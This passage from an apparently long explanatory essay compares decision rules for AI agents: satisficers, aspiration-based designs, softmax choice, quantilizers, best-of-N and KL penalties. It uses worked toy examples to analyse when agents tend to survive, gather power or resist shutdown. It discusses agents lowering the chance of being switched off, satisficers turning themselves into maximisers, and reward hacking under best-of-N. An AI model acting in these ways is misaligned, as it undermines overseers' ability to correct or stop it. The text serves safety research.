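Now suppose that Pac-Man searches as Simon's organism does. He considers the ghost first and looks at the fruits only if death isn't good enough. At t = 3, the same threshold as before, he chooses death whenever its utility is 10 or 5. This happens under four of the six goals, so most goals now lead him to choose death rather than survival.

| Threshold t | Uniform draw: B, A, ties | A first: B, A | B first: B, A |
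|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 2, 0, 4 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

This agent fails the test because its choice depends on the order in which it considers the options, as well as on their expected utility. If a goal gives death a utility of 5 and the cherry 10, the agent chooses death, because it considers death first and 5 is enough. If we swap the two utilities, the agent still considers death first and chooses it, even though the cherry now has the 5 that was enough for death.

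Turner and Tadepalli's result for satisficers therefore depends on the uniform draw. A threshold only divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the tie-break selects among the acceptable ones. The tie-break's effect depends on the threshold. When only one option is acceptable, as in the last row, all three agents behave identically.

The same holds for larger option sets. In the example with 100 outcomes, an agent that considers death first dies whenever death is among the acceptable outcomes. It dies under half of the goals if the threshold admits the best 50 outcomes, but under only 10% of them if the threshold admits the best 10, even though no other search order would make death more likely. Anyone who relies on a tie-break to keep an agent from gathering power therefore also has to keep the threshold low compared with what the agent could achieve.

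### Tie-breaks that real designs might have

Few engineers would build a planner that lists every acceptable plan and draws one at random, since that would lose the main practical advantage of satisficing, which is that the search can stop early. The planner will more likely return the first acceptable plan it finds. Many search methods try short plans before long ones, which often favours plans that don't involve gaining resources or disabling an off switch, since those actions usually add steps.

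But it favours A only while a short plan is good enough. Suppose a household robot has to make coffee in a house where someone switches it off on one morning in twenty. If the robot needs a 90% chance of success, walking to the kitchen is enough. If it needs 99%, the harmless plans, which leave the switch alone, are no longer good enough, and the search continues in the same order until it reaches a plan that makes a switch-off less likely.

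Choosing the acceptable plan that takes the least effort has a similar effect, but it can also favour harmful plans, since stealing a battery may take less effort than earning the money for one. Choosing the fastest acceptable plan is more clearly a problem, because the agent is then maximising speed, and more computers or money will often make it quicker.

A designer could also have the agent choose whichever acceptable plan changes the world least, measured against some baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing, gathering resources counts as a large change, so the agent usually chooses A. If the baseline is the current world, with the agent running and a hospital relying on it, allowing a shutdown could count as the larger change. The tie-break would then favour survival for a reason unrelated to the agent's goal.

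### Thresholds and bounded goals

People sometimes use "satisficer" for an agent with a modest goal, such as making at least 100 paperclips. Such an agent is still an optimiser if it maximises the *probability* of reaching that goal. It then has the same reason to keep checking and gathering resources as Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) distinguished a satisficer from a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He imagined a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure it has built ten, it has met its threshold, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then doesn't build more or obsessively count the ones it has, whereas the maximiser might.

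Suppose an agent can get 100 paperclips in three ways. It can order them from one shop, which works with probability 0.95, order them from several shops, which works with probability 0.99, or seize a factory and guard it, which works with probability 0.999. An agent that maximises the probability of success seizes the factory. An agent that accepts any plan with a probability of at least 0.9 finds all three acceptable. If it picks one at random, with equal chances, it seizes the factory one time in three. If it considers the simplest plan first and takes the first acceptable one, it never does. With a threshold of 0.995, seizing the factory is the only acceptable plan, so the agent does it under either selection rule.

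When every outcome is certain, an agent with a threshold of t picks among the outcomes with utility at least t. An agent that maximises a score of 1 for those outcomes and 0 for all others picks among the same outcomes, if there are any. The two differ only under uncertainty, when the maximiser can keep raising its probability of scoring 1. Since real plans are almost never certain to work, a bounded goal gives much less protection than it seems to.

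A threshold on expected utility doesn't make an agent cautious. A commenter on Armstrong's post described a gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise presumably none. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer finds the gamble acceptable even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. A maximiser whose utility is capped at nine paperclips values the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and will take a certain nine instead. Nobody has established that language models with bounded goals follow either rule.

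### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

Armstrong's main argument was that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. Writing U for utility, he argued that in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{some agent maximises }U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{some agent satisfices }U].$$

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes one with lower expected utility. Armstrong argued that a satisficer with a strategy for reaching its threshold can also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser choose the strategy, except in worlds where other agents penalise maximisers for being maximisers. Self-modification is the easier route when the original strategy is complicated and the modification is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers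 are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless we have exceedingly well-programmed criteria to stop them from modifying themselves in this way.

The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable whenever remaining a satisficer is, which is a weaker claim than the title of Armstrong's post. A satisficer doesn't prefer one acceptable option to another, so it has no reason to choose either. Armstrong remarks that the rewrite may be easier, but that is a reason to convert only for an agent that breaks ties by least effort. If conversion is one of 1,000 acceptable plans, an agent that picks uniformly at random chooses it one time in 1,000, while an agent that starts its search with the simplest plan might choose it every time.

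The inequality also assumes that the new agent competently maximises the same utility function. A satisficer that doubts it can write such a program correctly could find that the rewrite falls below its threshold.

The Pac-Man game shows what the extra option does to a uniform draw. Let Pac-Man have a fourth plan, which is to hand the controls to an optimiser. This plan always leads to the outcome with utility 10. At t = 3 he draws among three acceptable plans:

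| Utility of death | Acceptable plans | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Death, the fruit worth 5, handing over (leads to death) | 2/3 |
| 5 | Death, the fruit worth 10, handing over (leads to the fruit) | 1/3 |
| 0 | Both fruits, handing over (leads to a fruit) | 0 |

Pac-Man hands over the controls only a third of the time, but that is enough to make one side more likely under each of the four goals that used to be tied. The goals now split four to two in favour of B, exactly as they do for an optimiser. The average probability of death is still 1/3.

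In some cases, a satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a threshold of 9 paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. As a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Choosing between the 9 and the 10 with a second coin toss would raise her expected total only to 8.75.

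This example is sound but narrow. With a threshold of 8.5 or less, Sally would not need the rewrite. She also needs it only because she applies her threshold again after the coin toss. If she could choose a plan for the whole show and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 without changing her decision rule. Armstrong took this as further support because a satisficer that plans this way already acts like a maximiser. That is true of Sally because only one plan reaches her threshold. But another commenter pointed out that the original tie-break still applies when several whole plans reach the threshold.

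A satisficer could also leave its own program alone and build a maximiser as a tool. One commenter thought this was the real problem, because a tool for gathering resources may carry on unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. Armstrong replied that requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold in the future as well would lead it to blind itself or turn itself off once it had reached the threshold. Without new information, its expected utility could never fall.

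By 2015 Armstrong was writing about the missing tie-break more directly. His post *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, listed in LessWrong's *Satisficer* archive, appeared that March, and two more on how to define and create a limited satisficer followed within a week.

### Aiming at a target

A satisficer accepts any amount above its threshold, so it always accepts the maximum. SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents for which more isn't always acceptable. In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can write down a utility function that would be safe to maximise, so they propose that a highly capable AI system should not maximise any function of the state or history of the world. Instead, its users give it an "aspiration", a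 set of constraints on the results.

The simplest aspiration is a single number. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describe an agent that makes the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a target. In one example, a household robot shops for apples. It can walk to the market, where it will buy either three or six apples. It can take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. It can also stay at home and get none.

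The robot first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that remain possible after each action. These are 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for public transport, and 0 and 0 for staying at home. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. Public transport is the only action whose range includes the target. The target lies a quarter of the way up that range, so if the robot reaches the market, it aims for an expected total a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It does this by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. The expected total for the trip is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

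The robot could also meet the target by walking and buying three apples with probability 5/6, and staying at home otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any achievable target, whichever suitable actions it combines. The proof works backwards from the end of the task and requires a correct model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice.

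The freedom to combine actions is also dangerous, because the easiest way to meet a target is to maximise the quantity with some probability and minimise it otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues warn that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could do this by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. With an exact target, as with a threshold, the designer therefore still has to specify how the agent picks among the ways of meeting it.

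Aiming for an exact expected utility doesn't remove the tendency to survive either. Suppose that Pac-Man aims for exactly 5 when the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. If he takes the outcome worth 5, he dies under two of the six goals and survives under four. If he instead tosses a coin between the outcomes worth 10 and 0, he survives under two goals and has an even chance of dying under the other four. Both rules use only expected utilities, and under each, at least two goals favour survival for every one that favours death.

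To avoid the tendency, the agent must break ties by something other than expected utility, and SatisfIA plans to do so. Jacobs and colleagues suggest safety criteria such as how much an action changes the environment, how unusual it is, and how much it would enable the agent to change the world drastically. These criteria distinguish between outcomes for reasons unrelated to their utilities, so they could favour A, as a search order can.

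*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the algorithm to several quantities at once. For example, a user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step the agent picks one candidate action from all those available, by any method the designer likes. It also picks several others that could correct the expected totals if the first would take them outside the aspiration. It then gives the first candidate the highest probability that still keeps the expected totals within the aspiration. A designer can therefore use safety criteria to choose the candidates and still guarantee that the aspiration is met in expectation.

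Dima and colleagues' proof, in the version they corrected in February 2025, guarantees only that the agent meets its aspiration. It doesn't cover their safety criteria, which they call heuristic. Jacobs and colleagues described the project in 2024 as exploratory, with no clear conclusions. So the work shows that an agent can meet useful targets without maximising and still have some freedom in choosing its plan. It is still unknown whether generic criteria can steer that choice away from dangerous plans in a realistic environment.

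The designs only partly address Armstrong's argument. An agent that aims for exactly 9 paperclips has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot. But if a maximiser would make 18 and doing nothing would make none, the agent could also get an expected total of 9 by tossing a coin to decide between becoming a maximiser and doing nothing. Jacobs and colleagues recognise that an agent might cause others to maximise, but they leave a rule against this out of the project's scope for now. They also assume that programmers write the decision rule by hand, which excludes systems where a single trained neural network makes the decisions.

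## Randomised rules: softmax choice, quantilizers and penalties for deviation

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option is chosen. Other rules specify a probability for every option, so they don't need a separate tie-break. Researchers use them to model decision-makers that make mistakes, to make a learning system explore, and to stop a system from pursuing a faulty goal too hard. Each rule below combines a base distribution, which gives each option's probability before the goal has any influence, with a number that sets how strongly the goal changes those probabilities.

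### Boltzmann choice

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses option x with probability

$$p(x\mid u)=\frac{e^{u(x)/T}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{u(c)/T}},$$

where u(x) is the option's expected utility and T is a positive number called the temperature. Machine-learning researchers call this formula a softmax. An option whose expected utility is higher by T is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. At a low temperature the agent is close to an optimiser, and at a high one it draws almost uniformly.

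The rule uses only expected utilities, so it passes the five-step test at every temperature. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man chooses death when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns covers two of the six goals.

| Temperature T | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 | Goals favouring B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 and 2 |
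| 5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 4 and 2 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 4 and 2 |
| 20 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 | 6 and 0 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 | 6 and 0 |

The count changes when death is worth 10 and the two fruits together become as likely as death, which happens when

$$e^{10/T}=e^{5/T}+1.$$

With y = e^{5/T}, this becomes y² = y + 1. Its positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so T = 5/ln 1.618 ≈ 10.4. Above that temperature, an agent with any goal is more likely to survive than to die, though the tendency is weak. At T = 20, an agent that values death most still dies 42% of the time.

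Raising the temperature therefore makes the agent less responsive to its goal and increases the number of goals under which it probably survives, while the average probability of death stays at 1/3. This number changes at a temperature of about 5.5 for utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and about 14.4 for utilities of 10, 0 and 0. Temperature is measured in the same units as utility, so multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

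A Boltzmann-rational agent that values only death can still avoid it if there are many other options. Suppose that T = 1, death is worth 10 and every other outcome is worth 0. An optimiser would always choose death, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with two other outcomes would almost certainly do the same. Death is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 times as likely as each alternative, so with a million alternatives the Boltzmann-rational agent dies about 2% of the time.

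### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to the maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market. The operators care about whether it causes a crash, but its utility function leaves this out, so maximising that function could cause one.

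Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people have some reason to trust, such as a record of what humans do in the same situation. It ranks the options by expected utility and keeps them from the best down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last option would take the total above q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. The quantilizer then picks one of these options at random, weighted by the probabilities counted. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 10% of the demonstrations. With q = 1 it copies the demonstrations, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best option that has any base probability.

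Since the agent divides the base probabilities of the options it keeps by q and drops the rest, no set X of options can gain more than a factor of 1/q:

$$Q_q(X\mid u)\le\frac{P(X)}{q}.$$

Here P is the base distribution and Q_q gives the quantilizer's choice probabilities. If P models people who would cause a disaster one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100, whatever its goal.

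The same bound implies that the tendency to survive must disappear when P(B) is less than q/2. The agent then chooses from B with probability below 1/2 under every goal, so every goal favours A.

This does not contradict Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which assumes a uniform base distribution. With such a base and q = 0.5, Pac-Man dies with probability 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on whether death is the best, middle or worst outcome. Four goals favour B and two favour A, as for an optimiser. But a base distribution that people trust would hardly ever be uniform, because they trust it for making dangerous plans rare.

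Suppose instead that the base distribution gives death a probability of 0.9 and each fruit 0.05.

| q | Death best | Death middle | Death worst | Goals favouring B | Goals favouring A | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

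When q = 0.5 and death is the worst outcome, the two fruits fill 0.1 of the top half and death fills the remaining 0.4, so Pac-Man dies with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. At q = 0.1 the fruits fill the whole quota and he survives. At q = 0.05 the best outcome always fills the quota by itself, so he behaves exactly like an optimiser.

This agent fails step 5 of the test at q = 0.5. When death has utility 10, the agent chooses death with probability 1. If we give that utility to the cherry instead, it chooses the cherry with probability only 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, because relabelling the goal moves death's utility to the cherry but doesn't move death's base probability.

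Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to any base distribution in which every option in B is at least as likely as every option in A. The swapping argument confirms this for Pac-Man. If each fruit is at least as likely as death in the base distribution, a fruit that swaps utilities with death gets at least the probability that death had. So if death has a probability above 1/2 under some goal, each of the two swaps produces a goal under which a particular fruit has a probability above 1/2. Two fruits can't both have a probability above 1/2, so the two swaps never produce the same goal, and the ratio of 2 to 1 follows.

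### Drawing again until something useful comes out

Turner points out that the specified base distribution may differ from the one used in practice. If a quantilizer returns a plan that does nothing of interest, its users will probably run it again. For the result to be safe, plans must be safe with high probability *given that they do something interesting*, which is a stronger condition than being safe on average.

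Suppose that, of every 1,000 plans in the base distribution, 989 are dull, 10 are useful and harmless, and one gathers power. The power-gathering plan scores highest on the goal, followed by the useful plans and then the dull ones. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the top 100 plans, which are the power-gathering plan, the 10 useful ones and 89 dull ones. The chance of drawing the power-gathering plan is therefore 1%, which is within the bound. But if users discard every dull plan and draw again, that chance rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%, because they have in effect lowered q from 0.1 to 0.011.

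Filtering the base distribution beforehand has a larger effect. If designers keep only the 11 interesting plans and then quantilize among those with q = 0.1, the dangerous plan makes up 1/11 of the new base distribution and almost fills the top tenth, so the agent chooses it with probability 10/11.

### What quantilization guarantees, and how it did in experiments

Taylor's guarantee concerns hidden costs. Carey splits an agent's true performance into the explicit reward U that designers wrote down and an implicit part I that they left out. Suppose that I is never positive, so that the explicit reward can only overstate performance, and that the demonstrators' average value of I is at least −k. Then

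$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U+I]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

If the demonstrators incur a hidden cost of 1 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 incurs at most 10 on average. Taylor also proved that when the demonstrators' average is all we know about the hidden costs, no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this result the important part of her work, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

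The guarantee depends on the explicit reward overstating performance. If the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, Carey shows that only plain imitation of the demonstrators still has a guarantee. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the explicit reward was misleading. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but received reward for being far to the right, so an optimiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, and an optimiser leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per game, and Carey trained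 neural networks to imitate the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward.

The quantilizers had a better true score than the reinforcement-learning optimiser in all three games. A quantilizer did substantially better than an imitator of all the demonstrations only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks. The guarantee applied only in the pinball game, so the theory did not predict where the method would work best.

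The bound applies to an exact quantilizer, which the trained networks only approximate. According to a reply in the comments on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Taking the best of several samples

A simpler method is to draw N options from the base distribution and choose the best. This behaves much like a quantilizer with q near 1/N in each section of the ranking. The agent can choose from B only if at least one draw is in B, so the probability that it does is at most 1 − (1 − P(B))^N, which is never more than N × P(B).

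With a uniform base this is the best-of-k rule, which passes the test. With base probabilities of 0.9 for death and 0.05 for each fruit, the result depends on the number of draws, N. When death is the worst outcome, Pac-Man dies only if every draw is death, which has probability 0.9^N. When death is the middle outcome, he dies if no draw is the better fruit and at least one is death, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.05^N. With up to six draws, all six goals favour A. With seven to 13 draws, four favour A and two favour B. With 14 or more, four favour B, as they do for an optimiser.

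Developers use this method with language models, where it is called best-of-N. The base distribution is the model's usual output, and a second model, the reward model, scores the samples. When N is large, the method tends to find responses that score well because of flaws in the reward model, a problem called reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the chosen response beats an ordinary one in a direct comparison. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if the reward model ranks typical pairs of responses well and N is properly tuned, but that reward hacking can still occur when N is too large.

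Their remedy is a version that penalises a policy for how far its probabilities exceed M times those of the original model, for some number M. With this penalty, performance provably doesn't decline as N grows. This is close to Taylor's proposal, because a policy that maximises reward without ever exceeding the M-fold limit is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a related approach, lowering the score of responses that are atypical of the original model. Such a penalty treats options differently for reasons other than their utility, so in the Pac-Man game it would favour whichever outcome is common under the base distribution.

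### Penalties for deviating from a reference policy

Reinforcement learning often builds the base distribution into the objective. The agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines, together with the penalised objective, as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},\qquad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

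The weight β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Let x stand for a whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent does from start to finish, in an environment without randomness. We can then solve the problem exactly. Define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Under π*, each trajectory's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). If the reference policy is uniform, this is Boltzmann choice over trajectories with temperature β.

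### An entropy bonus

Many reinforcement-learning methods have no reference policy but add a bonus for randomness to keep the agent exploring. The bonus is a multiple of the policy's entropy, −∑π(x) log π(x), which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Over a fixed list of trajectories, KL divergence from the uniform distribution equals a constant minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising deviation from a uniform draw of trajectories.

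If every trajectory has the same reward, the agent picks one uniformly at random. When one branch leads to a single trajectory and the other to m, it takes the larger branch with probability m/(m + 1). For example, suppose Pac-Man's game ends at once if he goes left, but he faces ten more two-way forks if he goes right. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trajectories on the right, so he goes right with probability 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. An agent that tossed a coin at each fork would go left half the time.

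Pac-Man goes right because the bonus rewards random choices, and Pac-Man can't make any more choices after dying. The bonus directly rewards having options, and the agent has no goal that survival could serve, so this is not instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense. With a bonus of weight 1, death would need a reward 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,024) higher than that of every other outcome to become as likely as survival.

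The exact formula needs a deterministic environment, because the agent can't choose freely among trajectories when chance also affects what happens. The formula also counts trajectories rather than outcomes, so its results depend on how we describe the actions. In the earlier pixel-flipping example, a bonus for random button presses would be as large for a "dead" agent as for a living one, and the preference for survival would disappear.

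### A reference policy that usually chooses A

With a non-uniform reference policy, each trajectory counts in proportion to its reference probability, so the number of trajectories no longer matters by itself. If π₀ goes left 90% of the time, an agent with equal rewards everywhere does the same, even if 1,024 trajectories lie on the right.

The next table uses 0.9 for death and 0.05 for each fruit again, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

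| Penalty weight β | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 | Goals favouring B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.108 | 0.001 | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.595 | 0.101 | 2 and 4 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.889 | 0.805 | 0 and 6 |

A weight of β = 1 leaves the optimiser's count unchanged. As β rises, death becomes more likely than survival at β ≈ 1.7 when death is worth 5, and at β ≈ 3.8 when death is worth 0. At β = 10, death is more likely than survival under every goal.

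These weights mean nothing without the scale of the rewards. If the utilities were 100, 50 and 0, a weight of 10 would give the first row of the table. In practice, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes, developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which removes the dependence on scale. An agent can't get to an even chance of survival in this game without a divergence of at least

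$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51.$$

Any policy that stays below this figure favours A, whatever its goal and however large its rewards.

A quantilizer can raise a plan's probability to at most 1/q times its reference probability, but a KL penalty with a fixed weight β has no equivalent limit. Consider a plan with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 20β higher than that of every other plan. Under the KL penalty, the plan's odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, so the agent chooses it 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in 10,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues similarly that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting errors in the reward if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026)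 associates smaller KL penalties with more reward hacking.

The reference policy may also be less trustworthy than the people it describes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the reference policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. An uncertain predictor must give some probability to actions the person would never choose. Suppose a dangerous plan has a reward 5β higher than the alternatives, and the person would follow it one time in a million. With a penalty towards the person's true behaviour, the agent follows the plan about 0.015% of the time. With a penalty towards an uncertain predictor that gives the plan a probability of 1%, the agent follows it 60% of the time.

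Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though they think current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", but only as a theoretical alternative.

### The base distribution and the strength of selection

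Under each of these rules, a low base probability for B limits how often the agent can choose it. The limit depends on how strongly the rule selects. The last column shows the limits for the game with base probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Rule | Limit on choosing from B | When the limit ensures that every goal favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Probability at most P(B)/q | q above 0.2 |
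| Best of N samples | Probability at most 1 − (1 − P(B))^N | N of 6 or less |
| KL penalty | Odds at most P(B)/P(A) × e^{Δ/β} | β above 4.6, if utilities differ by at most 10 |

In the last row, Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest utility. The limits for the quantilizer and the best-of-N rule hold for any utilities, but the limit for a KL penalty weakens exponentially as Δ grows.

As q or β approaches 0, or N grows without limit, all three rules approach an optimiser that can choose any option except those with a base probability of exactly zero. If death and both fruits each have some base probability, however small, the optimiser's four-to-two ratio therefore returns once selection is strong enough. A uniform base produces the tendency even when selection is weak, and no amount of selection removes it.

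Designers have a reason to select strongly, because weak selection gives up much of the performance they want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it but also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar view by treating a quantilizer as a generative model (a system that produces samples resembling its training data) with all but the high-scoring samples discarded. To the extent that the quantilizer is more powerful than the underlying model, it is also more dangerous, and generating the discarded samples uses computing time.

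*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents, much as Armstrong argued about satisficers. The bound applies to the decision to build a successor, but it doesn't limit what the successor does afterwards. If people would build an unrestrained maximiser in one case out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one out of 1,000.

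## Choosing a whole plan or choosing step by step

So far the agent has mostly chosen once, from a list of every outcome it could bring about. But most agents act in many small steps, and we can apply a decision rule either to the whole plan or to each step as it comes.

Turner draws this distinction for random behaviour. A Pac-Man who presses buttons at random would probably die early, but one who draws a final outcome at random has to survive first, because nearly all the final outcomes come late in the game. Turner and Tadepalli count both kinds of randomness as retargetable. Their example of a random move comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps. The player has five possible first moves, so a random player has a 4/5 chance of picking one of any given four. That probability covers only the first move and doesn't show whether the player will still be alive ten moves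 later.

### A corridor with ten steps

To put numbers on Turner's distinction, we made up an example in which an agent moves down a corridor with ten steps. At each step it has two moves, one that kills it and one that takes it further. At the far end it can go straight to any of 100 final outcomes. Counting each death as a separate outcome, there are 110 outcomes in total. The calculations that follow are our own unless credited to a source.

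Consider two agents that have no goals. The first moves at random and gets through with probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The second picks one of the 110 outcomes at random, then does whatever leads there, and gets through with probability 100/110, or about 91%.

We can also describe the second agent as choosing step by step. It makes the first safe move with probability 109/110, because 109 of the 110 outcomes are still reachable after that move. It makes the second with probability 108/109, and so on down to 100/101 for the tenth, so it makes all ten with probability 100/110. It weights each move by the number of outcomes reachable after it, while the first agent gives both moves the same weight. This requires a map of the corridor, which the first agent doesn't need.

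Random play produces a very uneven base distribution over outcomes. A quantilizer that uses this distribution with q = 0.1 gets through less than 1% of the time, whatever its goal. An agent that plays out whole runs at random and keeps the best one needs 710 runs for a 50% chance that at least one gets through.

The next table compares more rules. Each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the percentages are averages over these random utilities. In the middle column, a satisficer with threshold t draws from all the acceptable outcomes at once. In the last column, the satisficer accepts a move if that move leaves an acceptable outcome reachable, and tosses a coin if it accepts both moves or neither.

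| Rule | Gets through when choosing an outcome | Gets through when choosing each move |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 91% | 91% |
| Satisficer, t = 0.9 | 91% | 60% |
| Satisficer, t = 0.8 | 91% | 35% |
| Satisficer, t = 0.2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Uniform draw | 91% | 0.1% |

The middle column is constant because every rule that ignores labels has the same average. For the satisficers' figures in the last column, at least one of the 100 outcomes at the far end is almost certainly acceptable, so the agent nearly always accepts the safe move. It also accepts the fatal move with probability 1 − t, and the coin then selects the fatal move half the time. So the agent survives each step with probability (1 + t)/2, and all ten with probability ((1 + t)/2)¹⁰.

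Only the optimiser behaves the same way in both columns, because a series of best moves leads to the best outcome. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.2 goes from nearly always surviving to nearly always dying, with the same threshold and goals. A uniform draw over destinations does slightly better than an agent that always wants to reach the end but makes the wrong move 1% of the time, since that agent's chance of making ten correct moves in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

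### A game in which planning ahead is deadlier

Choosing whole plans doesn't always favour survival. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again.

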